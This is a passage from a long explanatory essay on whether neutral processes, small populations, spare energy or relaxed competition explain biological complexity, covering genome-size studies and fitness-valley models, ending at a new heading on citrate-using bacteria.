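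His biological example is the ciliates, single-celled organisms that keep one nucleus for reproduction and another for everyday use. In the reproductive nucleus, stretches of unwanted DNA break up the genes. When the cell builds its working nucleus, it cuts out these stretches and joins the remaining segments by matching short sequences at their ends. As a side effect, the matching puts shuffled segments in the right order, so a mutation that shuffles them does no harm.

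A gene with six segments has 23,040 possible arrangements, counting both the order and the direction of the segments, and only one of them is unscrambled. If a mutation can flip any segment or run of neighbouring segments, 20 different flips can scramble an intact gene. After one of them has, only one of the next 20 possible flips restores the gene. The other 19 leave it scrambled and dependent on the matching system.

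Drift fixes neutral mutations whether they add dependence or remove it, but dependence builds up because mutation supplies far more of those that add it. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit note that the trend would reverse if mutation more often removed dependence, so this is not a general law that life grows more complex. The trend can also occur when selection fixes the mutations for another benefit. For example, a flipped stretch of DNA may spread because it helps chromosomes separate, carrying with it a gene that the flip scrambled to no benefit.

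Gene scrambling can still be reversed. Stoltzfus points out that a ciliate could unscramble a gene in a single step if the corrected DNA from its working nucleus got back into the reproductive one.

### An extra component in a proton pump

These arguments show that the process could happen. To test whether it did in one case, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), reconstructed proteins that had been extinct for hundreds of millions of years. They studied a pump that acidifies compartments inside the cell by moving protons across membranes. Part of the pump is a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other organisms with a cell nucleus, the ring has two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third, Vma11, which arose when the gene for an ancestor of Vma3 duplicated, and they need all three.

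The team compared 139 modern sequences from this protein family and calculated the most probable sequences of the ancestors. They then made genes for the ancestral proteins and put them into baker's yeast that lacked one or more parts of the ring. Such yeast can't grow in a lot of calcium chloride, so the team could tell from its growth whether an ancestral protein could do the missing protein's job.

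The ancestral protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. By the time of the last common ancestor of fungi, it had given rise to two proteins, one of which could replace only Vma3 and the other only Vma11.

To see what had changed, Finnigan and colleagues joined each ancestral protein to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed its place in the ring. The protein from before the duplication worked on either side, but one of its descendants worked only on one side and the other only on the opposite side. Each had therefore lost a connection that the other kept. Dozens of mutations separated the descendants from their ancestor, but one mutation from each branch was enough to reproduce most of this specialisation.

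This example shows the duplicated-gene process in a real molecule, which makes a neutral origin credible but doesn't quite establish it. On the team's six-point scale of growth, the ancestor scored four in yeast that lacked Vma3 and two in yeast that lacked Vma11, whereas each descendant scored six in its own role. The mutation that destroyed the ancestor's ability to replace Vma3 also raised its score as a replacement for Vma11 from two to four. These differences may partly reflect how well an ancient protein fits beside modern ones, but specialisation may also have helped. Finnigan and colleagues accept that fitness may have increased, but they argue that the losses are enough to explain the extra component and that nothing suggests Vma11 gained a new function.

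(Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe the ring as having ten proteins where Finnigan and colleagues have six. In both descriptions the component that fungi added fills a single place.)

### Surfaces that lock proteins together

Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups, and many of these groupings have no known use. Hochberg, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, proposed a reason why such groups persist. A protein's outer surface normally faces water. Mutations that make the surface repel water tend to spoil the protein's folding or make it clump, so purifying selection removes them. Once two proteins pair up, the surfaces where they touch no longer face water, so water-repelling mutations there become harmless. Once enough of these mutations build up, the proteins can no longer separate safely.

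The team tested this on steroid receptors, proteins that switch genes on in response to hormones such as oestrogen. They reconstructed the hormone-binding part of two ancestral receptors. The older one, from more than 500 million years ago, formed pairs, but the later one did not. When they altered the older protein so that it could no longer pair, they found no loss of function. But exposing the surface that pairing normally hides made the protein less stable and more likely to clump. The paired form has persisted for 450 million years, according to the Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020).

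The later ancestor no longer paired up, but it hadn't reverted to its earlier form. An extra tail on the same protein covered the patch that a partner used to cover. When the researchers removed the tail, the proteins didn't pair up again. Evolution had replaced the protein's dependence on a partner with dependence on the tail.

To see how general the process might be, Hochberg and colleagues also used mutation patterns measured in mice, yeast and two kinds of bacteria to estimate how many water-repelling components mutation alone would produce. The estimates were higher than a protein on its own could tolerate. In a database of hundreds of families of paired or grouped proteins, most families showed signs of this kind of locking.

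Most protein groups may still be useful, since a group that does something valuable also hides the surfaces where its members touch and will accumulate the same mutations. The experiment is strong evidence about why pairs persist, but it does not show why the first ones formed.

### Can anyone tell a neutral origin from an adaptive one?

Critics can fairly say that constructive neutral evolution is too easy to invoke. A researcher who can't think of a use for an elaborate structure can declare it neutral, even though it may have a use that nobody has found. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues concede that most proposed examples remain speculative and that the theory is still largely verbal. But Stoltzfus objects that when one proposed benefit fails, defenders of adaptive explanations can propose another, with no obvious point at which they have to stop.

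The philosopher Elliott Sober compares drift and selection by asking how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and counts it in favour of whichever makes it more probable. It isn't enough to show that a trait would be improbable under drift, because the trait might be just as improbable under selection.

One of Sober's examples is the length of a polar bear's fur. Drift would scatter the length around its ancestral value, while selection would move it towards whatever length works best. Suppose that the best length is 10 cm and bears now have 9 cm. Suppose also that drift would produce a bell curve around the ancestral length with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and selection one around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the ancestors had 4 cm of fur, today's length is about 28 times as probable under selection as under drift. If they already had 9 cm, it is only 1.2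 times as probable, which is hardly evidence at all. (The figures are invented, but the dependence on the ancestor is real.)

If deleting a component kills a cell, that is not evidence about how the component arose, because the cell would die under both accounts.

Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues recommend looking for evidence that would distinguish the two accounts. One method is to compare a complex structure with simpler versions in related species. Mitochondria have their own ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. Yeast mitochondrial ribosomes have 73 protein components and trypanosome ones have 126, yet both make a small set of similar proteins. If the larger ribosome does nothing extra, its additional parts probably weren't improvements. The method works best for recent additions, since later evolution has had less time to obscure their origins.

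They regard reconstructing ancestors as the gold standard, because it tests how well the simpler version worked. It can also provide evidence for selection. They cite a reconstruction of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in which the first step from single proteins to pairs may have been neutral. The next step, from pairs to groups of four, immediately gave the protein useful new properties, including cooperativity, in which binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next.

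Even this method can miss small benefits. Finnigan and colleagues judged growth by how well spots of yeast grew on a plate, which would not have revealed a 0.1% advantage, though selection can act on one that small in a large population. The proton-pump result is therefore strong evidence that the third component did not bring a large benefit under the conditions tested, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Anyone proposing an adaptive explanation would have to specify the small benefit before it could be tested.

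### The proposal that behaviour evolves in the same way

Nearly all work on constructive neutral evolution concerns molecules and cells. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit argue that it could also make animal behaviour more complicated. Behaviour depends on many genes, and one animal's actions can make up for another's defects, so there should be many opportunities for accidental masking.

The main example is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees. In one species, the workers bow to the queen, tremble while she taps them, and dash in and out of the cell where she will lay. One worker then lays an egg, which the queen eats before laying her own. Bees of other species push, grasp or freeze instead, yet queens placed among workers of another species often still lay.

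Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit suggest that the ritual began with workers simply tapping the queen with their antennae, which made her intent on laying. Suppose a mutation then made workers dart at her. Darting is usually aggressive and might otherwise start a fight, but a queen already intent on laying would ignore it. The mutation would be harmless and could spread by drift, and other odd behaviours could follow.

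The example is less convincing than the molecular ones. Trypanosomes need their editing machinery, but nothing in the example makes darting necessary for the bees, so selection would not remove a later mutation that abolished it.

Burying beetles, which feed their larvae predigested meat, are a better example. If fluid from the parents' mouths first reached the carcass by accident, it could have masked mutations that weakened the larvae's jaws, and these mutations could have accumulated until the larvae could no longer feed alone. In *Nicrophorus orbicollis*, larvae generally die without their parents' fluids even when researchers give them liquefied meat, while the larvae of some related species can survive without the fluids. Experiments on burying beetles have also linked parental care to greater genetic variation, much of which quickly disappeared when researchers removed the parents.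 This is good evidence that care masks harmful mutations, but it doesn't show that the masking made care more complex.

The broader evidence is indirect. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit cite a comparison by Ord and Garcia-Porta of models for 13 features of animal signals, such as the length of a frog's call. They say that the neutral model consistently beat the adaptive ones, but in their own table it came first for only seven of the 13. That is still respectable, since each neutral model had several rivals, but ordinary drift could produce the same pattern without any masking or dependence. They also list six cases in which differences between signals seem to follow drift, but they included only cases that supported neutral explanations and not adaptive ones, so the list can't show how common the pattern is. They acknowledge that the hypothesis remains to be tested, and say that the ideal evidence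 would be direct observation of the process or an unambiguous trace of it in genomes.

### Why this does not explain problem solving

At each step of constructive neutral evolution, the organism does about as well as before. The process may well explain why a cell uses 70 proteins to recover a message its ancestors could read directly, but it is unlikely to explain how an animal became able to do something its ancestors could not.

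An animal that remembers where it buried food has to store the location, recall it when hungry and turn the memory into movement, and these abilities have to work together. Masking allows changes that don't disrupt what already works, but it doesn't favour changes that make the parts work better together. If an improvement depended on 20 brain connections, each with one right setting and one wrong one, random settings would get them all right about once in a million attempts. But selection could keep each right setting as it appeared, if each one helped a little.

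Neutral evolution may still supply parts that selection later acts on. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that proteins may first have joined the ribosome because they happened to support defective RNA, and that selection on these proteins then made the ribosome faster or more accurate. Duplicated genes could play a similar role in the evolution of a brain. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit mention Terrence Deacon's argument that the complexity of human language is a sign of relaxed selection, not of strong selection for complexity. If he is right, relaxed selection might explain why language has so many interacting parts, but not why people can use them to communicate useful information, such as where to find water.

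## Do small populations and spare energy explain large genomes and complex cells?

The marbled lungfish has about 120 billion base pairs of DNA in a single set of chromosomes, roughly 40 times as many as a human and 6,000 times as many as the roundworm with the smallest animal genome. Most of the variation in genome size comes from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves and insert the copies elsewhere in the genome. Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025) confirmed this across several hundred animal species in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*.

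These insertions are usually neutral or slightly harmful. The harmful ones are hard to explain by constructive neutral evolution, because a spare part has to survive for a while before anything can come to depend on it. Biologists have proposed that complex organisms might tolerate so many spare parts because their populations are small, or because their cells have energy to spare.

### A harm too small for selection to remove

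Lynch based his 2007 case against adaptive explanations on population size. Large organisms have small effective populations, so selection often fails to remove slightly harmful additions to their genomes. Selection may later put some of the accumulated DNA to use, for example by turning a leftover sequence into a switch that controls a gene, but it played no part in adding that DNA.

The premise about population size is well supported. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, estimated effective population size (Ne) for 120 species whose cells have a nucleus. In a species with two copies of each gene, the expected neutral variation between individuals is 4Neμ, where μ is the mutation rate, so they calculated Ne from the variation and a direct measurement of μ. The median was 61,000 for mammals and 16 million for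 single-celled protists. Heavier, longer-lived and slower-breeding species had smaller values. For bacteria, they cite an earlier estimate of more than 400 million for the cholera bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*.

An added stretch of DNA escapes selection if its harm is well below the drift barrier, 1/Ne. The barrier is about 16 in a million for the median mammal and 2.5 in a billion for the cholera bacterium. In the mammal, an insertion that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in a million is only about 12% less likely to become fixed than a neutral mutation, by the diploid version of Kimura's formula, while in the bacterium it has practically no chance of fixation.

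Lynch expects extra DNA to be harmful mainly because it gives mutations more to damage. A cell has to recognise the ends of an intron to cut it out, and a mutation that makes them unrecognisable can ruin the gene. If recognition depends on 25 positions, and each mutates with probability u per generation, the intron adds a risk of about 25u per generation. Drift therefore outweighs selection when 25 × Ne × u is well below 1. For the mammal, with a mutation rate of roughly one in 100 million, this product is 0.015. Bacteria copy their DNA more accurately, with around one error in ten billion positions. The product for the cholera bacterium is about 1, so selection against such an intron would be only just strong enough to matter.

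### The correlation and the family tree

Because the harm depends on u and the strength of drift depends on Ne, Lynch and John Conery compared genomes with Ne × u in *The Origins of Genome Complexity* (2003). They studied about 30 species, from bacteria to flowering plants and mammals, and estimated Ne × u from variation at silent sites, places in a gene where a mutation leaves the protein unchanged. Species with low values had larger genomes, and the relationship accounted for 66% of the variation in genome size, which is high for organisms that live and reproduce so differently.

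Whitney and Garland (2010), in *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, objected that the species were not independent evidence. Mammals resemble each other in both population size and genome size partly because they inherited these traits, or the way of life behind them, from the same ancestors. Comparing ten mammals with ten bacteria could therefore produce a strong correlation that reflects only a single split long ago.

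They illustrated the problem with eight imaginary species in two groups. Across all eight, two traits rise together, with an r² of 0.62. Within each group, however, one trait falls as the other rises, so the overall pattern comes entirely from the difference between the groups. The remedy is to compare the two sides of each fork in the family tree, which counts the ancient split between the groups only once. In this example, that reduces r² to 0.01.

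Whitney and Garland applied the method to 29 of the original species. Six of seven features, including genome size and the number of genes, were significantly related to Ne × u before the correction, and none were after it. For genome size, r² fell from 0.64 to 0.08, though they caution that r² values from the two kinds of analysis are not comparable. The slopes show the change better. A tenfold drop in Ne × u went with a genome about 15 times as large before the correction and about twice as large after it, and chance could easily have produced the second slope.

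All seven corrected slopes were still in the direction Lynch expected, and Whitney and Garland acknowledged that the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect. But they also cited a comparison of 205 seed plants that found no link between Ne and genome size after accounting for ancestry. Even a link that remained after this correction would need careful interpretation, because species with small populations also tend to have large bodies and slow development, either of which might affect genome size directly.

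Lynch replied that population size and genome size change too quickly for distant ancestry to matter. For instance, he thinks some genome features shared by mice and humans evolved separately. He also argued that measurements of Ne × u are noisy, and that some features should appear abruptly once Ne × u falls below a threshold instead of changing linearly with it.

In *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, Whitney, Boussau and colleagues (2011) tested the first of these claims and found that related species did resemble each other in every trait, including Ne × u. They pointed out that an analysis that ignores ancestry in effect treats humans as no more closely related to mice than to bacteria. Noisy measurements weaken the original correlation as much as the one corrected for ancestry. They conceded that fitting straight lines may have been wrong for introns and transposable elements,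 but the data included too few species with high values to test for a threshold.

The critics' result depends somewhat on the tree. They treated all its branches as equally long, which is arbitrary. When they took the lengths from fossils or RNA instead, their standard method still found no link, but a more flexible one gave ancestry no weight and found the strong correlation again. That version fitted the data less well than the one with equal branches, so the critics have the stronger case, though by less than the drop in r² suggests.

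Bacteria posed a further problem for Lynch's theory, because a study of 42 pairs of bacterial genomes by Kuo, Moran and Ochman found that the lineages with more drift had smaller genomes. Lynch took this as support. He argued that drift lets genome size change in whichever direction mutation pushes it, and that mutation tends to delete DNA in bacteria and insert it in organisms with a nucleus. The logic is sound and fits the gene loss of bacteria that live inside hosts. But Whitney and colleagues objected that his earlier accounts had assumed insertion in both groups. If researchers can choose the direction of mutation after seeing the data, almost any correlation will fit the theory. Direct laboratory measurements of new mutations would settle the matter, but in 2011 there were too few.

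### Isopods underground and 807 animals

A better test would check what happened to the genomes of similar animals whose populations had shrunk at different times and places. Lefébure, Morvan and colleagues (2017), in *Less effective selection leads to larger genomes*, found such a case in asellid isopods, small freshwater relatives of woodlice. Surface species have repeatedly moved into dark groundwater, where food is scarce and populations are smaller. The team compared 11 underground species with close relatives that still live at the surface.

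The team measured selection with dN/dS, the ratio of the rate of changes that alter proteins to the rate of silent changes, which are mostly neutral. Selection removes most protein-altering changes, so the ratio is normally far below 1, but it rises when drift lets more slightly harmful ones spread. It was higher underground in eight of the 11 pairs, by as much as 59%. Rapid adaptation to the dark or the decay of genes that cave animals no longer need could also raise the ratio, but the team tested and rejected both explanations.

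The underground species had genomes about 25% larger on average, because repeated sequences had spread through them faster. Genome size was unrelated to body size or growth rate, which counts against the idea that selection had favoured large genomes for their effects on the body. These results are good evidence that weaker selection can enlarge a genome. They also count against surplus resources as the cause here, since the genomes grew in a habitat with less food.

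Marino and colleagues reached a different result with a much broader sample of 807 mammals, birds, ray-finned fishes, insects and molluscs. They also used dN/dS, and the raw data seemed to support Lynch. Differences in the ratio accounted for about 27% of the variation in genome size, but only 0.1% after the team allowed for ancestry. Mammals as a group have small populations and large genomes, and insects have the reverse, but animals within these groups mostly don't follow the pattern. Fishes with weaker selection had slightly more transposable elements, at least by one of the two methods used to estimate the ratio. In mammals, the same method suggested the opposite.

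Lewin and Eyre-Walker's estimates of Ne agree with this. Across 63 plants and animals, genome size was strongly related to Ne, but the relationship disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. Smaller populations did carry proportionally more protein-altering variation once the analysis separated sexual from asexual species. Drift therefore does weaken selection in these species, but weaker selection was not linked to larger genomes.

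Time scale may explain some of the disagreement. Variation within a species reflects roughly the last 4Ne generations, or about 244,000 generations for the median mammal. Transposable elements can build up over many millions of years, during which a population may shrink and recover repeatedly. In the isopods, for example, present-day variation was unrelated to genome size, but dN/dS, which reflects a much longer history, was related to it. The isopods have also lived underground for a long time. Lefébure and colleagues estimated when they moved there from the decay of a gene for a light-sensing protein, which is useless in the dark, and obtained dates from 2 million to 122 million years ago. But Marino and colleagues also used dN/dS, so time scale cannot be the whole explanation.

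More importantly, the samples differ in how closely related their species are. Two related isopods probably have much the same transposable elements and defences against them, which makes the effect of a change in population size easier to detect. A beetle and a bat differ in both, and in how quickly they lose DNA. Drift could therefore enlarge the genome of almost any animal that moved underground and still explain very little of why bats have more DNA than beetles. The effect is also small relative to the range of animal genome sizes, since it would take about 39 successive increases of 25% to get from the smallest animal genome to the lungfish's.

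Even close relatives don't always show the effect. LBBE, a biology laboratory in Lyon, reports that among 76 species of *Drosophila* flies, those under less effective selection had accumulated more transposable elements. But *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* compared sets of six and 15 species from a group known for very large genomes, and found no significant relationship between genome size and the effectiveness of selection. The salamander samples are small, but the result suggests that the isopods may not be typical.

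### Did mitochondria pay for complex cells?

The second explanation concerns a much older event, the origin of complex cells. Cells with a nucleus are typically far larger than bacteria and contain more internal machinery. All descend from an ancestor that had mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria. In *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010), the biochemist Nick Lane and the biologist William Martin argued that complex cells could not have evolved without the energy mitochondria supplied.

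Lane and Martin start from the fact that respiring bacteria make ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell, at the plasma membrane, which surrounds the cell's contents. If a round bacterium became ten times wider, its surface would grow a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold, so each unit of volume would get a tenth of the energy. It could fold more membrane inside itself, but they thought that respiration also needs genes close by to control it. Some giant bacteria contain tens of thousands of copies of their entire genome, but each copy takes energy to maintain and use, so the energy available per gene hardly improves.

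Mitochondria allowed cells to escape this limit because they lost most of their genes. Human mitochondria have 37. A cell could then have a huge area of energy-producing membrane while maintaining only a tiny genome beside each piece of it. Copying DNA takes only about 2% of a microbe's energy, while making proteins takes about 75%, so the surplus mattered because it allowed a cell to make many more kinds of protein, including ones that were not yet much use. Lane and Martin calculated that mitochondria permitted a 200,000-fold increase in the number of genes a cell could express.

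This is slack from surplus resources, which makes the harm itself smaller, whereas Lynch's explanation relies on stronger drift.

Lynch and Georgi Marinov tested the idea in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015) by estimating what share of a cell's lifetime energy use goes to a gene. They estimated that making one base pair of DNA takes roughly 100 molecules of ATP, and that building a bacterium with a volume of one cubic micrometre takes about 27 billion. An extra 1,000 base pairs therefore uses about 4 millionths of the cell's energy. If reproduction slows in proportion, s is about −0.000004, some 1,500 times the limit for the cholera bacterium. Selection would then remove the insertion even if it never damaged a gene. For an insertion this long, energy use seems to be a much stronger reason than the risk of mutation for bacterial genomes to stay small.

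A cell 2,000 times larger takes roughly 2,000 times as much energy to build, so the same DNA uses about 2 billionths of that energy. In a mammal, that share is thousands of times too small for selection to act on. Making RNA and protein from a gene takes additional energy, but Lynch and Marinov found that this share also shrinks in larger cells. The total is usually large enough for selection to act on in bacteria, but not in organisms with a lot of drift.

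The share of a cell's energy budget that a gene uses fell with cell size among bacteria as well as among cells with mitochondria. Lynch and Marinov concluded that genomes could have expanded without mitochondria. They added in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017) that cells with mitochondria are no more energy-efficient than bacteria. These findings make Lane and Martin's figures for energy per gene look less impressive, since a cell with 5,000 times the volume of a bacterium and five times as many genes will have about 1,000 times as much energy per gene because of its size alone.

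This undercuts the claim that mitochondria supplied the energy cells needed to support more genes, but it does not show that cells could have become big without mitochondria. In *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (2022), Paul Schavemaker and Sergio Muñoz-Gómez calculated when a cell that respires only at its surface would run short of membrane. They found no shortage at volumes up to about 1,000 cubic micrometres, a range that probably includes the earliest cells with a nucleus. Larger or faster-dividing cells would run short. Mitochondria may therefore have been unnecessary for the first complex cells but essential for many of their descendants.

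That seems the most reasonable interpretation for now, though it rests on calculations about cells nobody has seen. Complex cells appear to have evolved only once, so we can't compare independent cases, as with the 11 isopods, to check whether cells become complex after acquiring mitochondria.

Lynch and Marinov's result also makes the two explanations more compatible. Each gene uses a smaller share of a large cell's energy, so an extra gene does less harm. Large organisms also have smaller populations, which weakens selection against the remaining harm. The first effect is a kind of energy surplus, but it comes from cell size and does not require a special source of power.

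### From genomes to bodies and brains

All this evidence is about how much DNA and how many genes an organism can carry. As the onion genome shows, that is a poor guide to what the organism can do. The evidence also doesn't test the last step of Lynch's argument, that organisms later put the extra DNA to use. They certainly do so sometimes, but Palazzo and Kejiou complain that molecular biologists tend to find a function for one transposable element and assume that the rest have functions too. The best-known case is ENCODE, a large project to map biochemical activity in human DNA, which announced in its second round of papers that at least 80% of the genome had some function. Much of that activity is cells making RNA from almost any stretch of DNA, often at less than one copy per thousand cells. A messy genome would produce this RNA even if the RNA did nothing, so the activity is poor evidence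 that the DNA is useful.

Small populations limit what selection can build. In the median mammal species, a mutation that improves the brain will spread or vanish mostly by luck if it raises its carriers' number of offspring by less than about 0.0016%. Selection can still favour many improvements, since an advantage of 0.1% is about 60 times this limit.

By the same limit, drift is unlikely to account for large brains. If a mutation enlarged the brain enough to raise an animal's food needs by 0.1% and reduce its offspring by the same proportion, the harm would be about 60 times too large for drift to outweigh selection. Selection would normally remove the mutation unless food was so plentiful that the extra need did not matter, or the larger brain helped the animal enough to compensate.

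## Can relaxed competition produce what strict competition cannot?

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a planet where an eye has three parts, each of which requires 1% more food and is useless without the other two, so strict competition prevents the animals from ever evolving eyes. With no competition at all, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but the eyes would never spread. Alexander concludes that a species improves fastest somewhere in the middle, with enough slack for an unfinished eye to survive and enough competition for a finished one to spread.

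Alexander himself says that eyes on Earth probably did not evolve this way, because each stage was useful. But smaller features may well have stages that are not useful. Biologists call the less fit forms between a population and a fitter state a fitness valley. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives the most basic example, in which changing either of two touching units of a protein does harm, but changing both does none. Nobody knows how common valleys are. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) write in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* that biologists know very little about which arrangements of peaks and valleys are typical in nature.

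### Two ways across a valley

A two-step valley is enough to test Alexander's conclusion. Suppose a first mutation reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%. A second mutation is useful only alongside the first, and an organism with both has 10% more offspring than the original type. Each mutation arises once in a million births, and the organisms reproduce asexually.

In a small population, the first mutation can become fixed by drift even though it is harmful, and the second can then arise and spread. Kimura's formula gives the harmful mutation a 0.32% chance of fixation in a population of 100, compared with 1% for a neutral one. It arises only once every 10,000 generations, so it takes about 3.2 million generations to become fixed. The second mutation takes only another 50,000 or so, because it becomes fixed about one in five times it arises. In a population of 1,000, the first mutation has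 practically no chance of fixation, so the pair almost never evolves this way.

Large populations have another route, called stochastic tunnelling, in which the second mutation arises before the first has spread. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (2004), Iwasa, Michor and Nowak studied it in connection with cancer. In a population of a million, one new carrier of the first mutation appears each generation. Selection reduces the number of existing carriers by about 1% per generation, so new mutations balance the losses at about 100 carriers. Together they produce an organism with both mutations once every 10,000 generations, and about one in five of these organisms founds a lineage that takes over. The expected wait is therefore about 50,000 generations, although at any time only about one organism in 10,000 carries the harmful mutation.

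Ochs and Desai (2015) give the general formula in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*. Each new carrier of the first mutation has a chance of about 2μs/δ of starting a successful lineage, where μ is the rate of the second mutation, s is the final advantage and δ is the harm done by the first step. Here that chance is 2 in 100,000. The next table combines the two routes.

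| Population size | Chance that the harmful mutation becomes fixed | Expected wait for both mutations, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3.2 million |
| 350 | 0.002% | about 70 million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 50 million |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 50,000 |

The wait is longest in a population of a few hundred, which is large enough for selection to remove the harmful mutation but too small to produce many organisms with both mutations. The wait is shortest in the largest population, where selection is most effective.

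Alexander misses this because he considers perfect competition, where the less fit always die. In reality, a 1% disadvantage takes about 100 generations to eliminate a family, and a large population always contains some disadvantaged families that haven't died out yet.

### Which kind of slack helps?

In the population of 100, an intermediate level of competition is best, as Alexander suggests, but it only halves the wait for the trait. If competition weakens so that every difference in fitness is a fifth of its former size, the wait falls from 3.2 million generations to about 1.5 million. With no selection at all, the wait is about 2 million generations, and drift could then remove the finished trait as easily as it fixed it.

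In the population of a million, the same change makes almost no difference. Weaker selection lets carriers of the first mutation persist longer, but it also gives the finished combination a smaller advantage, and the two effects cancel in the ratio s/δ.

Surplus food could change only δ. If food is so plentiful that needing 1% more does no harm, but the finished trait keeps its 10% advantage, the wait in a population of a million falls from 50,000 generations to about 3,000. Lane and Martin's argument about energy in complex cells relies on the same kind of slack.

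However, the surplus has to last to help much. Alexander imagines disasters followed by dozens of generations of plenty. Fifty such generations would let the number of carriers grow from 100 to about 150, after which selection would slowly reduce it. The extra carriers would improve the chance of crossing by about as much as 60 more ordinary generations would, which is very little out of 50,000.

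Luck can also help a harmful mutation survive. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* simulates organisms that differ in fitness for reasons other than their genes. When these differences last for some time, they weaken selection against the harmful first mutation, and populations cross the fitness valley faster.

So far, crossing the valley has been the only way to improve. Usually, mutations that help immediately are also available, and one of them may lead to a dead end. Suppose a mutation with an immediate 1% advantage arises as often as those needed to cross the valley but cannot be combined with them. By Ochs and Desai's method, a population of 100 has about an 11% chance of crossing the valley before that mutation takes over. The chance is about 0.2% in a population of 350 and about 2% in a population of a million. Ochs and Desai call intermediate-sized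 populations the most "greedy" because they are the most likely to take the immediate improvement.

### Many small populations at once

Alexander mentions in passing that the best arrangement may be many semi-isolated populations that occasionally mix, rather than a single level of competition. The arithmetic supports this idea better than it supports his main conclusion.

If the million organisms are divided into 10,000 isolated groups of 100, any one group would take about 3.2 million generations to cross the valley, but the first to succeed will do so much sooner. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) shows that with a modest number of groups, the wait for the first success falls in proportion to that number. That would give about 320 generations here, but with so many groups the wait for the second mutation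 is no longer negligible. It averages about 50,000 generations in a group that has fixed the first. Once both steps are included, the first group finishes after about 5,000 generations, a tenth of the time the mixed population takes.

In complete isolation, the trait would stay in that group. Migration lets it spread, but migrants of the original type also enter groups that are halfway across, and can replace the harmful mutation there. Some rough figures show the trade-off:

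| Immigrants that each group receives | First group has both mutations after | Nearly all groups have both after |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 generations | 5,000 generations | about 100,000 generations |
| One per 100 generations | 6,000 generations | about 17,000 generations |
| One per generation | over 40,000 generations | hardly sooner than in a mixed population |

Bitbol and Schwab derived the range of migration rates in which subdivision helps most and checked it with simulations. In one example with seven groups, the divided population crossed its valley about 3.5 times faster than an undivided one of the same total size. They also found that subdivision gives no substantial benefit unless the groups are small enough for the first mutation to become fixed by drift, rather than large enough to rely on tunnelling.

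The benefit is much larger for a wider valley, such as Alexander's three-part eye. If the complete eye gives a 10% advantage and the other figures stay the same, a mixed population of a million would need about a billion generations to evolve it, because the population would almost never contain an animal with even two parts. The first of 10,000 isolated groups would evolve it in about 60,000 generations. But it is doubtful that groups of 100 could survive that long, because drift would also fix many harmful mutations that never become useful.

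### Wright's shifting balance theory

The American geneticist Sewall Wright argued in the 1930s that species often adapt in roughly this way. His shifting balance theory has three phases. First, drift carries a small local population into a fitness valley. Then selection takes it up the far side. Finally, the fitter population grows and sends out more migrants, which spread the new gene combination through the species.

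Wright's idea is more attractive for sexual species, because mating breaks up combinations of genes. When an animal with both mutations mates with one that has neither, and the two genes are on different chromosomes, only a quarter of the offspring inherit both. In a stable population each animal has about two surviving offspring, so while the combination is rare, the number of animals with both mutations roughly halves in each generation, even if the combination gives them a 10% advantage.

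Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) found in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that for such genes the wait in a large population grows exponentially with population size. The exponent is roughly Nδ²/s, where N is the population size, δ is the harm from one mutation alone and s is the advantage of having both. With a harm of 1% and an advantage of 10%, the exponent is 1,000 for a population of a million. The formula omits constant factors, but no plausible constant would matter for a wait that long. In a group of 100 the exponent is only 0.1, so sex does little to prevent a crossing. If the two genes are close together on the same chromosome, occasional mixing can even help, because it brings together mutations from different parents and rarely separates them again.

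This problem returns in Wright's third phase. Migrants with the full combination arrive in a population that has neither mutation, and most of their offspring inherit only one. Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli (1997) made such barriers a central objection in *A critique of Sewall Wright's shifting balance theory of evolution*. They accepted that the first two phases can occur, but argued that populations can often move between peaks without drift, for instance when a changing environment removes the valley. They also thought it would be difficult to assemble a complex adaptation from parts that evolved in different places. They reviewed the evidence and found few cases in nature that the three phases explained better than ordinary selection in large populations. Breeding experiments also had not shown that subdivided populations respond better to selection.

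Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in *The theories of Fisher and Wright in the context of metapopulations* (1998) that divided populations and interactions between genes are common in nature, and that experiments on flour beetles had shown selection between groups to be effective. These experiments are a fair answer to the claim that the third phase is too weak to matter. But the researchers chose which groups would found the next generation, and they did not observe a natural population crossing a valley by drift. More recent experiments have not settled the question. Bitbol and Schwab report that some subdivided populations adapted faster than undivided ones and others did not.

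The process the theory describes is therefore possible, but there is no good evidence that it is common. To find a case, biologists would need to know how fit the ancestors were at each step, and they rarely do.

### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

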